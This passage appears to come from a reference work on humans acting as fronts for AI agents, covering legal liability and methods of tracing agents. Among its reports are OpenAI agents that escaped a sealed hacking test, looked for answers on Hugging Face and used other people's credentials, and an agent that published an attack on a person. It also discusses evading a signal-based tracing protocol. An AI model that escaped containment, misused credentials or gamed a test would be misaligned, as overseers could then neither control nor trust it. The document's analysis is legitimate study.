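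The safeguards mostly protect the customer. According to the home page, customers should check a worker's verification, review the proof and only then release the money. The page describes no similar check on the customer's identity. In March, verification was optional, and workers paid $9.99 a month for it.

Workers often have to reveal a lot about themselves. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of the task listings called for proof of the worker's identity, and 24.4% required an outside account, for example to sign in or post something. Nearly half involved doing something in the physical world. If one of these tasks were part of a crime, the evidence would identify the worker much more readily than the customer, just as a gun trace identifies the buyer at the counter.

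Escrow does not always protect the worker either. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect this is common, since 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no workers recorded as hired. They may be right, but customers could also have closed listings they no longer needed.

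### Lending an identity

One of the impersonation listings on RentAHuman, posted through the ordinary website, offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to represent someone else's professional profile in job interviews and daily team calls, with complete discretion. Whoever posted it wanted to use another person's face and voice to hold a job.

North Korea's government has done something similar on a much larger scale. A worker overseas applies for a remote technology job under an American identity. The employer thinks it has hired someone in the United States and mails a laptop to the new employee's supposed home. The person who lives there connects the laptop and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. A home that hosts several of these machines is called a "laptop farm". The Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in such schemes and said that helpers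 had provided "their own, false, or stolen identities" as well as places to keep the laptops.

The host is the front here, along with anyone who knowingly lends a name. People whose identities were stolen are not fronts, though an employer's records may still lead investigators to them. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped run a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies. It brought in over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In April 2026 they received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026).

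Smaller hosts have received much shorter sentences. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who kept company laptops at their homes in separate schemes, were each sentenced to 18 months, the Justice Department announced. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that the two schemes brought in a combined $1.2 million. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities to North Korean workers in a scheme that also involved laptop farms. He was sentenced to 60 months, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

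These sentences have not ended the practice. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five devices per home, so each host accounts for only a small part of the business, and North Korea can lose some hosts and continue. Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. They say a third American, whom they did not charge, ran a shell company that facilitated the scheme.

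AI makes the workers more convincing. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to prepare for interviews, write code and communicate with colleagues, and that some seemed unable to do the jobs without it. But the AI is a tool in these cases, and the host fronts for the worker. The worker earns money for the North Korean state, according to the Justice Department (2026). An employer that discovered the AI use would still have to identify the host, the worker and the state.

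The same arrangement could serve an agent that did all the work itself. The employer would still see a laptop at an American address and an employee who answered messages, and the host would have the same tasks. Checking the employee's documents would not be enough to prevent this, because stolen identities belong to real people who may have clean records.

### A director for a program

Company law also creates a need for human fronts. A British company must have at least one human director, and a Delaware corporation can have only human directors. Even if software made all of a company's decisions, a person would still have to serve as a director.

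Most discussion of people serving as fronts for AI agents concerns imagined companies. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a "personless corporation" in his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. The company replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and finally buys back its own shares, so that nobody owns it. Dan-Cohen argued that corporate law did not prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice. A rule requiring human directors would not stop computers from running the company if the directors simply approved whatever the computers decided.

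In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do without the human director. A founder sets up a limited liability company, binds it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. It is doubtful that such a company would last, because many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for some time.

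Some companies have given software grand titles while leaving people in charge. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a program, Tang Yu, as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Both companies still had human directors with the usual legal duties. In these cases the software could have been a front for people, rather than the reverse, since a manager could present an unpopular decision as the program's.

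Anthropic's Project Vend came closer to a business run by AI. In 2025 a Claude model managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock and setting prices. Staff from a partner firm, Andon Labs, filled the shelves. Everyone involved knew whose experiment it was, so nobody acted as a front.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a person serving as a nominee director for an agent with no human principal. One reason may be that the agent would have little control over the nominee. A program cannot own shares, hold a power of attorney or sue, so it could not use the side agreements that protect a human owner, and a dishonest nominee could keep the company. The agent could keep the passwords and the cryptocurrency, but the nominee could ask the bank to reset access to the account. For now, investigators who find a company that an agent seems to run should expect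 to find a person behind both the agent and the nominee.

The person instructing an AI agent could still be well hidden. Knobel warns that an agent could hire a nominee, and this is most realistic when someone has told it to. The agent could find a stranger, arrange the paperwork and pay the fee, and the nominee might never learn who gave the instruction. Arbel and colleagues propose that each AI-run company should have an identifiable human owner, but the owner on record could also be a nominee.

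### Signing for the machine

A director holds an office with legal powers, but some people take responsibility for a machine's actions without having much power over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation that built it.

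One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand, which they rarely did at that altitude. They reacted wrongly, and much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but argues that responsibility should depend on how much control people really had, including how well the system had prepared them to take over.

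A human reviewer who approves an AI agent's work can also serve as a front. Suppose an insurer's software rejects claims and an employee has thirty seconds to confirm each rejection. The rejection letter carries the employee's name, but the employer chose the software and set the pace. If managers know that the employee cannot check the decisions and still present the approval as independent, they meet much of Rubel and colleagues' test for agency laundering.

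Other signers have control but don't use it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a case in a New York federal court, and ChatGPT invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. LoDuca was not a moral crumple zone, because he could have looked up the decisions in a few minutes.

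Experiments suggest that even skilled reviewers miss many AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 45% when it was wrong.

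The suggestions in this test were invented, and reviewers may do better when they know a system's weaknesses. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Human review is therefore likely to add less accuracy as models improve, even though the reviewer remains just as easy to blame.

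Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for oversight that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot provide. Green argues that such policies can make faulty software look acceptable while shifting responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. An organisation could test its reviewers by slipping known errors into the work they check and counting how many they stop.

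### Invented people

An agent can also invent a person instead of using a real one. It could open online accounts under made-up names and use them to support its own requests or to pressure someone who had refused those requests. An investigator looking for the people behind the accounts would find nobody and would have to trace the agent instead.

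## Who is liable when the principal is hidden or the front is a machine?

A human agent who hides the principal is usually liable on the contract, so the other side has someone to sue. When the agent is a program, the other side may first have to find the people or companies behind it.

### Name the principal or pay

In 1988 two Norwegian exporters shipped salmon to a Boston dealer named Curran, who traded as Boston International Seafood Exchange, Inc., a company that did not exist. When the exporters sued him for about $255,500 in unpaid bills, Curran said he had only been acting for Marketing Designs, Inc., a company he owned. Marketing Designs had originally sold motor vehicles and was dissolved in 1983, apparently for not filing the required papers.

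In *Atlantic Salmon A/S v. Curran* (1992), the Appeals Court of Massachusetts reversed a trial judge's decision in Curran's favor and ordered him to pay the whole debt. The exporters had known that Curran represented some company, so his principal was unidentified rather than undisclosed. He was still personally liable because he had never told them which company it was.

Curran had filed a certificate with the city clerk that linked Marketing Designs to one of his trading names, and the trial judge thought the exporters could have looked it up. The appeals court held that an agent must reveal the principal and that the other side has no duty to investigate. If courts reasoned the same way about AI agents, an operator could not rely on a register entry that the other side had never seen.

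Once the other side finds an undisclosed principal, it can sue the principal as well as the agent, and the principal can sue on the contract. Dempster, in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine*, calls this anomalous, because the other side didn't know the principal existed when it made the contract. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, defends the doctrine as efficient, on the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. An agent can simply name the principal, while a seller might need to hire an investigator to find out who it is.

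A human agent who is personally liable for a $255,500 bill also has a reason to name the principal who ought to pay it. A program has no money of its own to lose, so a seller who deals with one loses a possible source of information as well as a defendant. Someone injured by a program's actions loses the same two things, because a person who commits fraud on a principal's orders is personally liable for it and a program is not.

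### Whose contract does a program make?

American law partly fills this gap by treating what a program does as the act of the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, lets programs form binding contracts. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, under which a contract can be valid "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A man whose shopping agent orders a thousand pizzas cannot refuse to pay merely because he never saw the order.

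He might still argue that he never authorised so large an order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains how the law treats this argument when the agent is a person. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another office by nine the next morning, and the assistant picks a $150 courier when others charge $100 or $75. The assistant had authority to do so if they reasonably believed the manager would want it. A program has no beliefs, so a court might ask whether a reasonable seller would have taken the order as genuine. For example, a pizzeria that receives an order for a thousand pizzas from a private house should probably telephone to confirm it.

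In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

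The tribunal read the airline's argument as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

*Moffatt* was an easy case because everyone knew whose chatbot it was. The decision does not bind other courts, although it is often cited as a landmark. The tribunal found Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Neither *Moffatt* nor the electronic transactions law helps victims who do not know whose program they dealt with.

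### Guilt through an innocent helper

Most civil claims do not depend on the principal's state of mind, but for serious crimes prosecutors must usually prove intent, knowledge, recklessness or another guilty state of mind, as well as a criminal act. A principal who works through others may not have performed the act, and the people who did may not have known what they were doing.

In the sixteenth-century case *Saunders and Archer*, English law held a man responsible for a killing that someone else unknowingly carried out. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. Because she didn't know the apple was poisoned, she was an innocent agent, and the law treated Saunders as if he had given it to the child himself. He was guilty of murdering the child even though he had meant to kill his wife. Archer, who had advised him on the poisoning,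 was not guilty of helping to murder the child because he had not agreed to that killing.

A person who knowingly helps with a crime is an accomplice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by Joshua Krook, quotes the English rule that an accomplice must know "the essential matters which constitute the principal offence". A worker who rents a van knowing it is for a bank robbery meets this test, but one who thinks it is for moving furniture does not.

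Many real helpers fall between the two because they suspect something and decide not to ask. Courts can treat this as wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Carelessness is not enough. A worker who accepts $200 from an anonymous customer to collect envelopes of cash from elderly strangers would have trouble claiming innocence, especially if the worker told the customer not to explain.

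Principals can also be wilfully blind. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiment who turned a dial towards profit could tell themselves that the machine chose the method. A business owner who gives an agent a sales target, sees signs that it is lying to customers and turns off its reports does much the same, but is guiltier because they suspected the lying. An owner who never suspected anything is not wilfully blind, however foolish their instructions were.

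### Can an AI divide a crime until nobody is guilty?

Krook argues that AI agents could leave nobody criminally responsible. In one example, a user gets around a model's safeguards and tells an agent to carry out a terrorist attack. The agent pays one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack and a third to rent storage space. Others find out where a big sporting event will be held and buy tickets. Each task is legal, and none of the workers knows about the other tasks.

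Krook works through five scenarios: an agent that commits a crime its user never wanted, a criminal user, an unknown user, a group of users, and a network of agents. For each, he asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, nine are no, and ten depend on what the person knew or how careless they were. He concludes that the law has a "responsibility gap".

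The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine negative answers are for the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. Another is for the unknown user, who may be guilty but whom the police cannot find. A seventh seems to be for the developer in the network of agents, whose liability Krook rates as "very unlikely", but a user who set up the network to commit a crime would still be liable. The remaining two are for the user and the developer of the agent that went astray. A crime also does not need four guilty parties, so there is no gap if one person planned it and everyone else is innocent.

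The terrorist in Krook's example would be guilty, because the workers are innocent agents, like the wife with the apple, and the program that hired them is a tool. Dividing the work protects the workers and makes the plot harder to notice and prove, but it gives the planner no defence. Krook accepts that responsibility moves up the chain to whoever coordinated the crime, provided the coordinator is human.

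There is a gap in liability when no human intended the crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has hired people and built an illegal pyramid scheme. If the user is horrified and shuts it down, there may be no one to convict, since fraud generally requires dishonesty or intent. If he keeps the scheme running, he is responsible from then on. A user who checks on the agent is therefore innocent only for a short time, but one who deliberately avoids looking could escape liability for much longer if nobody can prove he suspected anything.

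Liability also depends on how far the agent goes beyond the crime the user intended. Krook relies on older English cases that held accomplices liable for a further crime if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intent. If a user orders a burglary by software and the agent also runs a blackmail campaign, the user is therefore harder to convict of the blackmail than Krook suggests.

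The second problem is that the user may be hidden. Krook notes that when the worker is the only identifiable person, the police will have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. This happens to money mules, and it could also happen to workers who had no reason to suspect anything.

Krook would make it a crime to knowingly get around a model's safeguards, and would hold users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The safeguards offence would help against users whose aims are hard to prove, but it would need an exception for safety researchers. Strict criminal liability for workers is a bad idea because it would punish the person who bought the backpack for an attack, but not the person who ordered it. Compensation is a better remedy than prison when nobody intended harm.

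### Making the user pay

The simplest approach to compensation is to treat an AI agent as a tool, so that whoever uses it is responsible for the results. Desai and Riedl defend a version of this approach, arguing that AI agents are software, however much they resemble workers. They also argue that engineers can restrict what an agent can do, and that these restrictions may be stronger than the threat of firing a human. They use agency law as a list of harms that designers should prevent, not as rules for the software to obey.

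But a tool's owner is generally liable only for carelessness, and the user of an unpredictable program can say that nobody could have known what it would do. Borrowing rules from agency law could make this worse. Kolt quotes a warning that a principal's liability depends partly on control, so operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards to prevent this escape from liability. Under their rule, using an AI agent instead of a human one would not lower anyone's duty of care. A court could either presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, or ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed and used it acted reasonably. An adviser who must put clients' interests first would owe them the same loyalty when software gives the advice.

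Their best argument is that victims should not have to prove what a program meant, because the reason for requiring proof of a person's actual state of mind does not apply to programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of crossing the line by accident. Programs have no such fear and no liberty to protect.

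The people who run programs do have liberty, however, which limits the argument. An objective standard works well for damages. It would not matter whether MJ Rathbun's operator had privately wanted the attack on Scott Shambaugh. A court could ask whether a reasonable person would have let an unsupervised agent publish under those instructions, and then left it running for six days after hearing of the harm. The standard works less well for prison sentences, because it would convict people of serious crimes for carelessness.

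Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An airline could therefore no longer use Air Canada's argument in a Californian court. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the State Assembly approved the final bill by 78 votes to none, and the law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

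AB 316 creates no new liability, though, and it applies only to civil claims. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In a negligence case, arguing that "nobody could have foreseen this" may protect a defendant in much the same way as arguing that "the AI did it by itself". *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. The test should be whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A user can foresee that an agent rewarded only for sales might lie, even if they can't foresee which lie it will tell.

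Vicarious liability would go further. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. A program cannot legally commit a wrong, so a court would have to ask whether the act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it. The court should also be wary of carrying over the exception for acts outside the scope of work. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage for private reasons, for which the company would often not be liable. If operators could use the same exception, they would claim that every embarrassing act by their software fell outside the scope of its work.

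Strict liability avoids this argument because the victim need only show that the agent caused the harm. Krook suggests borrowing from Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, liable for the damage it does regardless of fault. For other animals, such as dogs, liability generally depends on the keeper knowing about the particular animal's dangerous traits. Krook worries that users often won't know that their agent is dangerous, but this matters only if the law treats agents like dogs rather than tigers. Under the Act, someone who loses an animal also remains its keeper until another person takes it over, which would be a useful rule for abandoned agents.

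The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* makes a similar comparison with farm animals. It points out that switching to an open-source model would not protect companies, since whoever deployed the model would still be liable. Strict liability also removes most of the benefit of deleting an agent's instructions after an accident. A negligence claim may fail without those records, but a strict-liability claim can succeed if the victim can prove whose agent it was.

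But a larger penalty makes hiding more valuable. In the model at the start of this reference, a front saves the principal an expected *p*(1 − *q*)*S*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *q* the chance that investigators then trace the principal, and *S* the principal's penalty. If *p* is 50%, *q* is 20% and *S* is $10,000, hiding saves $4,000. If strict liability doubles *S*, hiding saves $8,000, while the expected cost to a hidden operator rises only from $1,000 to $2,000. Honest operators, who do not hide, would pay most of the increase. Strict liability for users is still worth having when the principal behind a harmful agent is not hidden, but it does little against hidden principals unless *q* rises too.

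### Making the vendor pay

When the user has disappeared, the company that made or hosts the model may still be easy to find and able to pay. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. A large vendor will often rank high on both.

Product liability is the most natural basis for such claims. Ayres and Balkin liken a model that falsely accuses a real person of invented crimes to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each would owe a duty suited to its role. If a user breaks the safeguards, the vendor can argue that the user caused the harm. Krook would accept that defence only when the attack was sophisticated, so that vendors could not benefit from weak safeguards.

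American courts have only begun to test these ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. He lost partly because he had not shown that the company was negligent.

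A third case concerns whether a software vendor can be an agent in the older, legal sense. Derek Mobley says that screening software from the company Workday unlawfully filtered out his job applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting candidates. The ruling was preliminary and made no finding of discrimination, but it suggests that when the front is a program, a court can still find a second defendant in the company that supplies it.

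The European Union has gone further by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

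One provision is much like the rule applied to Curran. If a victim cannot identify a responsible company within the EU, the victim can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. Like a human agent, the distributor must name someone or pay, and the victim does not have to investigate.

The directive will still miss most of the cases in this reference. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not for purely financial loss or a damaged reputation. Someone tricked out of their savings by an AI agent could not use it, and neither could Shambaugh. A model that does exactly what a fraudster asks may not be defective. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims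 over AI easier, including claims against users, but withdrew it in 2025.

Vendor liability also depends on knowing which vendor to sue. Outsiders could not tell which company's model had produced MJ Rathbun's attack. Making every possible vendor pay would spare the victim from having to identify the right one, but careful companies would then pay for their competitors' mistakes.

### Giving the machine its own money

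The law could give a program something to lose by letting it own property. Shawn Bayern's design, a company without human members that is bound by agreement to follow a program's decisions, would do this without a new statute. Its main advantage is that a victim would have a named defendant, perhaps with a bank account. But if the account were empty, the victim would have nobody else to pursue, and the founder could have taken out the profits before leaving. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and that the law should ban them.

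Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a broader objection in 2017. They argued that if software were a legal person, people would use it as a shield, assigning their liabilities to a machine that could not pay or be hurt by punishment. Institutions have already used legal persons this way. A group of governments set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors could not recover the money from the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

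Arbel and colleagues try to answer this objection by proposing "A-corps", companies owned by humans and run by AI. The owner would give each A-corp's unique digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. No contract or payment would legally count as the company's without the certificate, so every one that counted could be traced to the owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

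Arbel and colleagues base their case for going beyond human liability on a comparison with Wal-Mart employees. Managers cannot watch every employee, but an employee knows his own plans and can easily decide not to carry them out. AI agents likewise make countless decisions that no person reviews. An agent that could lose the money it needs for computing power would have a reason to obey the law and to keep the certificate from agents with other aims. They expect badly guarded A-corps to lose their money and disappear, leaving the better organised ones.

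This might work for an agent that intends to stay in business. It is much less convincing for one that only needs to complete a single fraud, because it has no use for money it might lose next year. Certificates would also make little difference to an agent that breaks into a computer or sends threats, because neither requires anyone to recognise a contract. Arbel and colleagues accept that few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they propose legislation.

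Bryson and colleagues' objection also still holds in part. A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, and a principal could own an A-corp with $50 in its account. If the owner had taken reasonable care, the victim would bear the rest of the loss. An A-corp improves on ordinary user liability only if it has enough money to pay for the harm it is likely to cause, or if its owner must make up the difference.

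*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can get the practical benefits of personhood without granting it. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, the paper separates whether an AI system is a legal person from whose intent and responsibility its conduct establishes. A court can attribute an agent's conduct to its developer or user without deciding that the agent has rights. This is more attractive than full personhood because it adds no new party for people to hide behind. But attribution only helps a victim if the responsible person can be found. When the operator is untraceable, an agent with its own assets would at least leave the victim something to claim.

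Some American states have ruled out the most direct form of AI personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited state bodies from recognising it in 2024. These laws prevent a court from treating a chatbot as a defendant in its own right, as Air Canada seemed to want. They probably would not stop an A-corp or Bayern's company, because in both cases the legal person is the company, not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

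## Can an AI agent be traced to the person who runs it?

Investigators can sometimes trace an AI agent to the account billed for its model, but the account holder may not be the person giving the agent orders. Even finding the account can be hard. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, had a detailed record of what intruding agents had done on its systems but did not know whose they were.

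### How two investigations met

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack by a swarm of AI agents that left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff used the log to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials (passwords, digital keys or other data that a system accepts as proof of identity or authority) the agents had touched. But staff could not tell from the log which model powered the agents, or whether it ran on a vendor's servers or the attacker's own.

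OpenAI had the missing records. Its agents had been taking a hacking test in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. They got out and searched for the answers on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing yet connected this activity to the break-in.

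The two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also uncovered the stranger's account and the name of an OpenAI server.

This was an easy case in some ways. OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so nobody had to look up a customer. It had not wanted the attack, and it contacted Hugging Face itself, which a principal who wanted to stay hidden would not have done. Tracing the agents still took a week from their last reported actions against Hugging Face on 13 July.

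The agents had also used other people's identities. One found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. OpenAI (2026) said publicly that the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. An investigator who followed the logins would have reached these account holders first, although they had no part in the attack.

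### Putting a signal in what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues argue that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases like this one but is too slow if agents cause many incidents at once. Their protocol deliberately creates the kind of match that the two companies found by luck. Suppose an agent is sending scam messages to pensioners:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, takes over one side of a conversation and includes a distinctive signal in its reply.
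2. It notes when the agent read the reply.
3. It sends the signal and a short time window to each participating vendor, which searches its records of the sessions active in that window.
4. A vendor that finds matches produces a ranked list of sessions and the accounts behind them. It can then investigate, warn or suspend an account, or give the authorities its details through a legal process.

This requires a way to put text in front of the agent. That is simple if the agent answers messages, but if it chooses its own targets, investigators have to place signals where it is likely to go next. A signal in the wrong place reveals nothing, but it does not implicate anyone else.

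The simplest signal is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model. But some codes don't reach it, because an agent may summarise a web page before the model reads it, or transcribe a code incorrectly from a phone call. An operator can also rewrite incoming text to remove anything that looks like a marker.

Chocron and colleagues therefore developed signals based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. These survive many changes of wording, but each is common on its own, so the investigators use a secret combination of *k* properties, drawn at random from a list of *n*. The vendor reports any session that contains at least *m* of the *k*. A list of 30 properties gives 142,506 possible combinations of five.

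A calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each of five properties appears in 10% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. About 41% of conversations will contain at least one, but only 0.9% will contain three or more.

### How accurate is the search?

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and an agent solving hacking exercises. The results below are for combinations of five properties, when no one was trying to evade the method.

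| What the agent read | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Requiring all five properties on web pages cut false matches to 2.0% but also cut detection to 86.3%. The false-match rate for hacking exercises is less certain because it comes from only 150 sessions. Marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than unmarked ones, which may have made detection look better than it was.

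Even a low false-match rate is a problem when the vendor searches many sessions. If a million conversations were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 15,000 false matches in a search for the one responsible session. The strictest setting that Chocron and colleagues highlight for conversations lowers the rate to 0.20%, which would still produce 2,000 false matches, and that setting finds only 79% of marked conversations.

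Repeating the test would help more. If the agent stayed in contact and investigators used a new combination each time, three rounds with a 1.5% false-match rate each would leave about three false matches in a million and still find the right session about 90% of the time. This assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, but a long conversation with many ordinary properties could match repeatedly.

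Searching for exact strings takes fairly little computing, and the time grows in proportion to the number of sessions active in the window, not the size of the vendor's whole archive. Chocron and colleagues measured this on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, far fewer than a big vendor might have to search. Signals based on meaning take more computing or storage, because the vendor has to run a classifier on each session or keep some of the model's internal data for a while.

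Operators who know about the method can weaken it. Rewording incoming text reduced matches only slightly for web pages and hacking exercises, but more for conversations. More targeted changes removed many more matches, but they also removed information the agent needed, and agents solved fewer hacking exercises. A scammer who sends thousands of messages may still accept a less effective agent to avoid being traced.

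Nobody has tested the protocol with a real vendor's logs. The tests used synthetic conversations and agents powered by small models. The method also depends on vendors keeping records and searching them honestly. It could have found MJ Rathbun's operator, who switched between vendors, only through a vendor whose model had processed the signal.

An agent cannot be traced through a vendor if its operator runs the model on their own computers, because no vendor has any records. Chocron and colleagues point out that serious attackers still use hosted models. For example, a group that Anthropic suspects was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. But attackers can also run open-weight models on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after commercial models had refused to process the attack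 data.

The protocol might have shortened Hugging Face's search. The company could have planted a string in files the agents were reading and sent it to the main vendors. But OpenAI would have found the string only if it had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as those of its customers' sessions.

### Identifying an agent in advance

Another approach is to make agents prove who they are, or whom they act for, before a gatekeeper lets them act. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes how this was discussed at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Two working groups discussed how identifying a piece of software differs from identifying one running copy of it. A separate session considered how to trace delegation between agents.

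The difference matters because a million people may run the same software, so knowing which product sent a request does not show whose copy it was or what its user had allowed. If an agent creates a subagent, a service might need to know about either or both. Flanagan notes that a service can also check an agent's authority without learning who gave it. These discussions about how standards should work have not yet produced a common way to trace agents across the web.

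China has begun issuing identity codes to AI agents. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the national standards body released seven guidance documents in June, partly to deal with weak traceability. By late July, officials had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a Chinese news report.

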